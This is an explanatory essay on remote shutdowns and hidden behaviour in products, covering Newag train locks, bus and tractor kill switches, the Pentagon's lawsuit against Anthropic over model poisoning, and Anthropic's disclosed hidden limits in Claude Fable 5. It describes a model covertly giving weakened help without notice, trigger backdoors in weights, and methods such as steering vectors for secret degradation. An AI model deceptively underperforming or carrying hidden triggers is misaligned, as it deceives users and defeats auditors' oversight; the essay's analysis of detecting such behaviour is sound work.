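The trains failed before Dragon Sector arrived, and SPS hired the team because of those failures, which is evidence against the claim that the team planted the locks. Newag has since given up that claim in court. In its copyright suit, which Woźniak quotes, Newag concedes that "no modified Software was installed" during the researchers' work.

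SPS could in principle have altered the software earlier, but it was paying penalties for every idle day and nearly lost the contract. Newag's chronology also weakens this theory, because it records that on 2 June 2022 the railway told Newag about two more trains that had developed faults before going for overhaul. Operators in Kraków, Opole, Warsaw and elsewhere also had affected trains.

The remaining possibility is that an unknown third party with physical access installed the locks. That person would have had to put different sets of locks into several operators' trains, target the workshops of Newag's competitors and write a special rule for Newag's own site. Whoever removed the button sequence must also have known that it existed and been able to update the trains.

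Woźniak describes a further clue in the cab displays, which run separately from the control computers. The displays warned about infringing Newag's copyright, apparently when a train moved despite having earlier stood still for more than 21 days. The standstill lock in the control computers also used a figure of 21 days. In its white book, Newag cites the warnings as proof that the hackers knew they were breaking the law. When Woźniak asked what triggered the warnings, Newag's spokesman replied that the company did not know, "as we are not the authors".

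Newag's technicians could also unlock trains. In their December 2024 follow-up talk, *We've not been trained for this*, Redford, q3k and MrTick report that operators told a parliamentary group they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, and that the job took ten minutes. Newag called such work "diagnostics, verification, and validation". This does not prove that the technicians knew what had caused the lock, because they might have cleared it by restoring standard settings.

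Poland's national computer emergency team judged the researchers' conclusions trustworthy, according to Woźniak, and the researchers told their German audience that they were "100% certain" of them, 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* reports. The code and the revived trains are very strong evidence that the locks existed and worked against independent workshops. By far the most likely explanation is that Newag put them there, but this is an inference. Newag is right that code does not show who wrote it, and unlike HP and Volkswagen, it has admitted nothing. An investigator with access to Newag's source code and release records could settle the matter by rebuilding a given version from the source and comparing it with the copy in the train.

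The safety argument is separate from the question of authorship, and it has some force, since few passengers would want strangers rewriting the control software. The researchers took the same view. According to Woźniak, they changed only settings, which are stored in a separate memory from the program, because a modified program would have needed new certification before the train could carry passengers. They therefore left 31WE-015 unrepaired, since its lock depended on the date and no setting could release it.

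### Whether an owner may decompile

EU copyright law normally reserves copying and decompiling a program to the copyright holder, and neither SPS nor Dragon Sector had a licence from Newag. Their defence relies on the EU Court of Justice's *Top System* ruling of October 2021 (case C-13/20), about a Belgian public body that decompiled a supplier's program to switch off a faulty function. The court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile all or part of a program without the vendor's permission to correct errors that affect its operation, including by disabling a function that interferes with the proper working of the application. The purchaser may decompile only as far as the correction requires and must respect any conditions in the contract.

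Newag argues that no one involved was a lawful purchaser of the control software. It says the railway bought the trains but never a licence for the software, so the railway had no right to decompile it and no such right to pass on to SPS. If that is right, a railway could own a train but have no right to repair the program the train needs to run. A court would also have to decide whether a workshop and its consultants may exercise the owner's right on its behalf.

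Newag also argues in its suit that the researchers corrected no error. It says they changed a parameter, which is not a repair, so they did not need to decompile anything. Woźniak answers that they could not have known which parameter to change without understanding the program. The court's wording also supports the researchers, because it covers disabling a function without requiring that the function be accidental.

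Newag's argument is perhaps strongest for the months of decompiling after August 2022, when the team could already start a locked train. But a train whose settings had been reset would lock again the next time it stood in the wrong workshop for ten days, and the owner could not prevent that without knowing what triggered the lock. The argument also requires Newag to say that the researchers did not change the software, so Newag cannot blame them for the locks.

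### The proceedings

The authorities heard about the locks long before the public did in December 2023. SPS complained to the competition office, UOKiK, in the summer of 2022. According to Newag, the office declined to open a case because it considered the matter a civil dispute over access to software. SPS alerted the national cybersecurity response team on 5 December 2022, according to Poland's digital ministry, the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji.

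After the publicity, UOKiK began a preliminary inquiry into possible abuse of a dominant position. Such an inquiry has no accused party and is meant to establish whether there is a competition case. UOKiK says that from December 2023 it sent more than 50 requests for information, including to Newag and Dragon Sector. The anti-corruption bureau (CBA) has been auditing one region's contract for 17 Newag trains since March 2024, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

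In the main criminal investigation, prosecutors in Kraków are examining whether someone deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss, as Bilewicz (2024), then acting National Prosecutor, told parliament. A year later Myrcha (2025), a deputy justice minister, wrote that the evidence so far did not support a charge of endangering the public. He said one of the investigation's most important aims was to identify who introduced the limiting mechanisms. The prosecutors planned to ask a scientific institution how the trains were built and how the software went into use. The Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, the infrastructure ministry, declined to answer a member of parliament's questions about the case because the investigation was still running. Newag has also filed criminal complaints against SPS and the hackers.

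Newag's civil claims are before the District Court in Warsaw. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, July 2024) reported that Newag was suing SPS and Dragon Sector for defamation and copyright infringement and wanted €1.37 million for damage to its reputation. It also reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the time its customers' trains had stood idle, and that Newag had given operators a free software licence. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to exclude the public. A lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Polish civil-society group, told Woźniak that the suit might be an attempt to silence public debate. Techdirt was still covering the dispute about two years after the first presentation, in *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts*. None of these official statements and reports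 mentions a charge against Newag or a ruling on who wrote the locks.

### What the railway had that an AI customer lacks

The code was stored on computers in the railway's own trains. The researchers had those computers on their desk, so Newag could not stop them from extracting it, though this took weeks of skilled work. A hosted AI model runs on the vendor's machines, so the customer cannot copy its memory, and the terms of service may also forbid reverse engineering.

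The researchers could also compare the locked trains with trains that still ran. Otherwise, they would have had to search a computer's entire memory for a few decisive values without knowing which values were normal. The customer of a hosted model can compare today's answers with last month's, or one account's with another's. But answers vary even when the software is the same, and the customer cannot check whether the same software produced both sets.

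The locks were discovered mainly because they stopped the trains from running. If they had made the trains accelerate 5% more slowly, SPS would probably have handed the trains back without calling a hacker. Even the false compressor fault was easy to doubt, because a mechanic could inspect the compressor. A customer whose AI model starts writing slightly worse code has no such part to inspect, and may conclude that the task was hard.

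## Remote shutdown of buses, tractors, chips and military AI

Newag argued that it could not have changed the Polish trains' control software remotely, because that software had no network connection. Many newer machines have one, and the maker usually controls the other end. Remote shutdown means disabling a product over such a connection after the sale. People often call the mechanism a kill switch.

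### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, has more than 100 electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese-Made Buses Can be Halted Remotely*. EVMagz reports that in the summer of 2025 Ruter tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain. The site was at Sandvika, and Bus-News reports that the test was called "Lion Cage". According to Fortune (2025), working underground blocked external signals. Any signals the testers detected therefore came from the buses or from their own equipment.

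Ruter tested whether the buses could spy on people and whether the maker could interfere with them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras had no internet connection. But the Yutong bus had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, to the control system for its battery and power supply. The connection was for diagnostics and over-the-air software updates. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, although nobody could drive it remotely.

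Ruter established that a channel existed and where it led. It did not report that anyone had sent a stop command or found one in the software, and it did not accuse Yutong of misusing its access. The finding is weaker than it may sound, but a maker that can replace software in the power system hardly needs a ready-made stop command, because it could add one in the next update.

The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, but this is little evidence of a difference between Chinese and European buses, because the VDL was three years older and such updates have become common in new vehicles. Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but an intruder might have been able to use the maker's update channel without the maker's help.

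Yutong called remote control technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval. It said these updates affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not the systems that control the vehicle. It also said it keeps EU vehicle data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt and uses the data only for maintenance and to improve performance.

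Ruter and Yutong disagree about what the channel can reach. Both could be right about approval, since Yutong may well ask before every update. But it matters to the operator where the approval is enforced. If Yutong's own software checks for it, the operator has to trust Yutong, because a maker could choose to update without asking.

Ruter's remedies let it do that check itself. The bus's systems were only loosely connected to each other, and a single route linked the outside world to the critical functions, so a firewall on that route could isolate the bus. Ruter is also delaying incoming signals so it can examine updates before they reach the vehicle. Someone still has to work out what an update does, though, and the Polish researchers needed months to decompile the trains' software. Ruter has also tightened its requirements for future purchases and asked the government for national rules.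 Its experts compared the buses' functions to those of a 2016 car and expected the risk to grow as driver assistance connects more of the systems.

### Tractors and solar inverters

In two other cases the machines did stop. CNN reported on 1 May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it travelled more than 1,100 km to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked the combine harvesters remotely. CNN's source was a contact of the dealership, who knew the machines' movements from their GPS units.

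Deere advertises tracking and remote diagnosis as features of its JDLink service, so a buyer can know that a machine is connected. But tracking a machine is different from immobilising it. CNN quoted no contract term about locking and did not make clear whether Deere or the dealer sent the command. Few people objected to this use, but the writer Cory Doctorow soon pointed out that the same power would work against a farmer who had paid for the tractor, and that anyone who broke into Deere's systems might acquire it.

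The second case involved solar inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and some other countries, and their screens showed a message saying they were not allowed to be used there. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the inverters had been disabled from China and that it could not determine how many were affected. The shutdown led to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American supplier of inverters that Deye manufactures.

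Deye reportedly answered that the units lacked certification for those markets, that its distributor agreements barred sales there, and that a built-in authorisation check had shut them down automatically. A household that bought from a reseller had signed no such agreement, so the behaviour was hidden from it until the message appeared. If Deye's account is right, the check was already in the inverter when it was sold, and cutting the connection to China afterwards might not have prevented the shutdown.

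### China's questions about the H20

Governments have raised the same suspicion about the hardware that runs AI. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no technical finding about the H20.

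Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post on 5 August that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw that attackers could exploit and owners could not remove. That is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't show that any particular chip lacks one. Buyers can't easily check the denial, because they can't inspect most of the circuits. However, a Chinese data centre could run its H20s with no outside connection, so that a remote command could not reach them even if Nvidia's denial were false.

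The American proposals concerned location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to carry a means of verifying where they are, so that the government could detect smuggling. One method relies on timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds,

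distance ≤ (200 km/ms × 10 ms) / 2 = 1,000 km.

A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built similar location software, which customers could choose to install.

A location check requires the chip to respond to a query but does not by itself let anyone shut the chip down. It would become a shutdown mechanism if the chip also stopped working after a failed or missing check. Isolating the chip would then trigger a shutdown rather than prevent one.

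### The Pentagon's accusation

The most detailed argument about remote control of an AI model took place in two American courts in 2026. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's Claude models for national-security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, directed that AI contracts must permit any lawful use. Anthropic would not drop the two restrictions. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut its products out of military systems.

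Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes its main points. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour mid-operation, and that the model could also "drift", or degrade, as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

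The Pentagon repeated the argument in a court filing later in March. According to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon wrote that Anthropic might act "before or during" operations if the company felt someone was crossing its red lines.

Michael's evidence that Anthropic might want to do this was thin. He cited the company's refusal of the contract terms, its statements to the press and an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press articles in the court record, the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The government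 did not dispute that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The Pentagon's conduct also fitted poorly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth allowed up to six months to remove Claude, and the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

### Anthropic's answer

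Anthropic replied mainly with facts about how the military runs the model. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company said that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a department system to change or stop a running model. It cannot see the department's prompts or how the model is used. Claude Gov has a monitoring function that scores prompts for risk, but the California order notes that Anthropic cannot read the scores and that the function cannot intervene.

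The company also said that a deployed model's weights stay the same until somebody replaces them. Anthropic therefore trains a new model instead of patching the old one, and the customer installs the replacement. Before the new model goes into use, cloud providers and the department test its security and behaviour. Their testers give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

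Much of this rests on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who is not a neutral witness. But the Pentagon and its contractors operate the systems he described, so they were well placed to contradict him. They offered no evidence that he was wrong about access to deployed models, and the California court treated the point as undisputed.

The government's argument then changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government was telling the California court that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver an update with sabotage already in it. Its lawyers wrote that real-time access to the deployed model was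 not the department's "true concern".

Anthropic's strongest facts don't rebut this version of the accusation. The company concedes in its brief that it can influence the models before deployment, which is when someone would train a trigger into them. A 2025 dispute at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was a harmless example of such influence. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. Nothing suggested malice, and the refusals were easy to notice. A model that answered every question but gave slightly worse answers to some would have been much harder to catch.

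Anthropic answered the concern about poisoning by pointing to the department's tests and to motive. It argued that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms without complaint and stayed in the supply chain. This argument is some evidence that Anthropic was not planning sabotage in early 2026. It does not rule out sabotage by a disgruntled employee or a later change of mind, and it gives the customer nothing to check.

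### What the courts decided

The two laws define supply chain risk differently, and that difference largely decided the cases. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that this means covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms. She set the designation aside, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

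The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and Lin observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. She also noted that the department never discussed its own testing in its record or explained why tests would miss drift or hidden biases. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

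The challenge under the other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, went directly to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the law firm Jones Walker, it asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them or their updates. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department unhappy with a model could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

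On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges answered the kill-switch argument by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A static model is safe from later interference only until the customer replaces it, and a military that wants current AI will keep replacing its models.

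Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's terms or be called a threat.

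The majority's reasoning would apply to almost any company that trains and keeps improving an AI model, and it gives such a company no technical standard to meet. The Pentagon also did not identify any hidden behaviour in Claude. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and only the contract enforced them on military systems.

The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

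### Three claims that need different evidence

"There is no kill switch" can mean that no remote channel exists, that no update can arrive without the owner's approval, or that the product does not already contain a trigger. Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from people using evidence for one claim to address another.

The owner can settle the first claim without the vendor's cooperation by isolating the product from outside networks. Ruter could do this with a firewall because it knew of the single route out of the bus. The Pentagon can do it because Claude runs on systems that the department and its contractors control. The owner has to find every SIM card and antenna, and also control access by the vendor's staff. Michael argued that cleared Anthropic engineers could affect a model after delivery. Anthropic answered that such engineers get access only when the department grants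 it, and that they work under the department's supervision. If these conditions are met, the department hardly needs to trust Anthropic's denial of a remote kill switch. An ordinary customer of a hosted AI service cannot isolate it this way, because using the service requires a connection to the vendor.

The second claim concerns who can change the software. Makers commonly protect updates with a digital signature, a code computed from the update and a secret key. The device checks the code and rejects any file that someone else wrote or altered. This keeps intruders out but does not restrain the maker, who holds the key. The owner can block an update only if the device also requires a signature made with the owner's key, or if the update must pass through a gateway that the owner runs. Ruter's delay on incoming signals is a simple version of such a gateway. Operators could enforce Yutong's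 promise to ask first if the buses rejected every update that lacked the operator's signature.

For an AI model, the same arrangement lets the owner decide when to replace the weights and ensures that the version in use is the one the owner tested. The owner also needs proof that the machine is running that version. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about its software, is meant to provide that proof. Neither measure shows what the approved version will do, because signing a file of weights confirms only which file it is, whether or not it contains a trigger.

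Suppose a vendor trains a model to give slightly wrong distances whenever a prompt mentions a certain country. The owner approves the model with their own key and installs it on an isolated network, and the weights never change. When an analyst later types the country's name, the model gives a wrong distance. The analyst supplied the trigger, so no outside signal was needed. A date can also be a trigger, since many AI applications put the current date into the system prompt. The locks on Newag's trains were an earlier example in simpler software. They responded to dates and places and needed no network.

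Network isolation, signed updates and fixed weights therefore do not weaken the third claim. A model with fixed weights still responds differently to different inputs, and any trigger in the weights remains for as long as the owner uses the model. Keeping an old version would protect the owner from triggers in later ones, but the owner would miss out on improvements. Comparing versions helps less than it does with firmware, because a newly trained model differs from its predecessor in many answers for innocent reasons, and a difference on one topic does not stand out.

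The department's testing is the only evidence in the Pentagon case that bears on the third claim. It has some value, especially because Anthropic doesn't run the tests and can't see the department's real prompts. A vendor in that position would have to guess which inputs occur in operations but never in evaluations. But a country's name would not be a hard guess, and tests that never include the trigger can't reveal it. The department could have told Judge Lin that its tests might miss a hidden bias for this reason, though the same would have been true of every other company's model. The alternative to testing is to look for the trigger in the model's weights.

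## The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, while the courts were still considering the Pentagon's accusation, Anthropic itself disclosed a hidden behaviour in Claude. It wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that the model would deliberately give less effective help to people building the most advanced language models, without notifying them.

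*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's original wording, which the company has since replaced. The limits covered work such as building pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a new model's first and largest round of training), spreading training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

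Anthropic handled other risky subjects openly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that a weaker model would answer certain Fable 5 requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said that classifiers detected these requests, Claude Opus 4.8 answered them, and users were always told. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8.

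Outsiders could see how much the open safeguards reduced performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5, the version without the relevant safeguards, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no comparable figure in its passage on the hidden limits, so a reader could not tell whether a limited answer would be slightly worse or useless.

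### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It did not reveal which it used for which requests.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. The vendor's server might add an instruction to stick to textbook methods, or delete a detail from the user's question, while the user's screen still shows the original question. Prompt modification is probably the easiest of the three to expose, because models sometimes repeat their instructions when a user asks. An added instruction also lengthens the input, and developers whose programs call the model through the API receive a count of the input's length. But Anthropic produces that count and could leave out its own additions.

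A steering vector changes the model's internal computation. As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to a concept or a tendency. To find one, a researcher can run the model on two sets of examples, such as careful code and careless code, and subtract the average activations:

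v = average(careless) − average(careful).

While the model is answering, the server then replaces the activations h at some layer with

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength. A value of zero changes nothing, a moderate value makes the answer more careless, and a very large one usually produces nonsense. Anthropic's researchers had already used this technique on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing its behaviour by pushing its activations along directions linked to emotions.

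Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) changes the weights, but only a small number of them. In its best-known form, the vendor leaves a large table of weights W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A server can keep this add-on in memory and apply it only to flagged requests, so one customer gets W and another gets W′ under the same model name.

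With all three methods, Fable 5 still writes the answer, in its usual fluent style and under its own name. The user sees no refusal or change of model, but the ideas in the answer may be worse. Asking the model would help little, since it cannot reliably detect whether the server has altered its activations. Checking the stored weights would not help much either, because prompt modification and steering leave them unchanged and a PEFT add-on can be stored in a separate file.

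Anthropic's early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, according to the revised card's section on the model's possible welfare. Anthropic compared these effects to "answer thrashing", in which an earlier model kept going back and forth between answers. With the released version of the limits, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without them. Anthropic did not say whether the reasoning failures had also stopped.

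A clumsy limit might therefore show up in the model's reasoning before it does in the answer, but customers would have difficulty checking. They can read a summary of the reasoning, but a classifier blocks requests for the full text, according to *Refusals and fallback* in Anthropic's current developer documentation.

### Why Anthropic limited the model, and why in secret

Anthropic imposed the limits because it thought Fable 5 might speed up AI development elsewhere. It worried that other developers might build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing this rule by technical means would avoid helping the people most willing to break it. According to thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that the main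 targets were foreign adversaries, whom contract terms and account bans hardly deter.

Anthropic gave its reason for the secrecy only when it apologised. Its developer account said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one, it said, could be aimed more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

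When fallbacks are visible, users can tell whether a wording worked, so an evader can keep rewording a request until it gets through. thezvi quotes a user who reported, perhaps as a joke, that Fable 5 would help with interpretability research as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and avoided the word "improve". To stop such tricks, the vendor has to block many similar requests too, most of them innocent. If evaders can't tell which wordings work, the vendor can limit the block more closely to the requests it wants to stop.

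### The objections

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel website, drew attention to the passage on the day of the release. He had trained his own models for ranking search results, and he pointed out that ordinary companies now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago. Ready (2026) wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that if Claude gave him bad advice on such a model, he could not tell whether it was confused, his problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had applied. He would at least have turned to another tool after a refusal, but he might put a weakened answer straight into his product.

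Other critics thought the policy served Anthropic's own research. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects why this was the only subject without a visible classifier, and concluded that the measure was far more about protecting the company's lead than about safety. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried to do the same.

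Anthropic's own documents give this objection some support. In the card, Anthropic presented the restriction as a way to reduce risk, but it now tells developers that the category covers help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Safety and profit are compatible motives, and thezvi considers both legitimate. But a company that secretly weakens its rivals' tools is doing the same thing whichever motive it has, and an outsider can't tell how much weight each had here.

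The limits were also in tension with Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which asks the model to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, rather than "deceptively sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the limits plausibly broke this commitment from outside the model, because Anthropic trained Claude to be open about its shortcomings and then put a system around it that hid them. The same card also assessed the risk that the model would undermine research at other AI developers on its own initiative.

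Forethought worries more about other uses of the same methods. A vendor could switch on a change for one political group or one person and remove it soon afterwards, and a government could press the vendor to do so. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to pledge not to use undisclosed changes of this kind, and to publish a "system spec" that covers the whole product, not just the model.

In partial defence of Anthropic, thezvi notes that every AI company inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, often through training whose effects the company only partly understands. That is true, and it makes outrage at Anthropic alone look selective. The Fable 5 limits were still unusual because Anthropic designed them to recognise particular customers' work and to disguise reduced effort as full effort.

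### Whether secrecy stops evaders

Hiding the limits to deny evaders feedback would work best against people who check only whether a request gets through. A serious AI laboratory can also run the code, measure its training speed, and ask other models the same question. A small company with one training job and no spare chips has fewer ways to check, so the secrecy could have misled innocent users for longer than it misled the organisations Anthropic was worried about.

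Publishing the policy also gave away part of the advantage. A rival who had read the card knew that any answer about training infrastructure was suspect and could use another model for that work. Full secrecy would have kept the advantage until someone leaked the policy, but it would also have removed customers' only warning.

Anthropic's claim about false alarms is more persuasive. A hidden limit probably can be narrower, so fewer users would hit it by mistake. But each mistake does more damage, because the affected user is unaware of the limit and relies on the answer. Suspicion also spreads well beyond the affected users. thezvi argues that if a hidden limit on 0.03% of requests makes people worry about 3% of requests, a visible limit on 0.3% would be less disruptive.

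Anthropic warned that visible safeguards would cause more false alarms for a while, and its biology classifier shows how broad such safeguards can be. In August, after the reversal, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back.

The outcome was better for frontier model development. By September, Anthropic counted this category among those with few false positives, though the figure is its own and may partly reflect how few people send such requests. The company also began charging for refused requests in this category, which makes it expensive to probe the classifier on a large scale while keeping refusals visible. If these measures work as Anthropic reports, it could have avoided a hidden safeguard by taking more time to build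 a narrow one.

### The reversal

The hidden policy lasted about two days. On 10 June, an Anthropic spokesperson apologised to Fortune for "not getting the balance right" and said the company would make the limits visible, Goldman reports. On 11 June, the company issued a revised system card listing the changes. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Lambert added a note to his article saying that the change addressed a key concern but did not fully repair the broken trust.

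Under the revised card, requests about frontier model development trigger a classifier, just as requests about cybersecurity do. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the newest Opus model then answers, and the user learns which model it was. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason and a category. Developers can have another model answer automatically instead, and the response then records the switch.

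Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to Fable 5 stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive, so outsiders had little time to try the new arrangement. The model later returned, and the restriction is still in force for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Opus 5 now answers flagged requests, with a notice and a label on the reply. The classifiers also scan files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

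These notices tell users about each intervention when it happens, which the June policy did not do, but they still depend on Anthropic's honesty. Anthropic's server fills in the API response field that names the model, and even a correct name would not reveal whether the server had applied a steering vector to Fable 5.

### What testing could have found

Suppose Anthropic had published nothing, and an auditor had tried to find the limits by sampling requests at random from all of Fable 5's traffic. If each request has a 0.03% chance of being affected, the chance that n requests include at least one is

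1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ.

The chance that a sample includes at least one affected request reaches 95% at n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9997, or about 10,000 requests. The auditor would still have to recognise the weakened answer. A sample of that size contains three affected requests on average and, if the model ordinarily gets one request in ten wrong, about 1,000 ordinary failures.

No outsider can draw such a sample, because customers see only their own requests. Anthropic expected the effects to fall mostly on fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If these organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, about 30% of their requests would be affected (0.03% / 0.1%). If they were heavy users and sent 1% of the traffic, the share would be 3%. A hotel chain could send a million requests without triggering the limits, while an AI laboratory might trigger them every day.

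An auditor who correctly guessed which subject was limited could do much better than random sampling. For example, if Fable 5 solved 80% of a set of training-infrastructure tasks at full strength and 60% when limited, testing about 80 tasks in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

But only Anthropic could supply an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. The auditor could instead check whether Fable 5's usual lead over Opus 4.8 shrank on these tasks, though that lead already varies widely. In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, but led by only 17.4 to 15.5 on AutomationBench. A smaller lead on one subject would therefore be only weak evidence of a hidden limit.

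Ready found the limits by reading the system card, but nobody outside Anthropic could check how often they applied. thezvi saw many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate must be far above 0.03%, but Anthropic published no data that would have settled the question. Without the card's paragraph about the limits, users who got poor answers would have had only suspicions, like the people who accused Claude of sabotaging their code in November 2026.

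## The November 2026 claims that Claude sabotaged users' code

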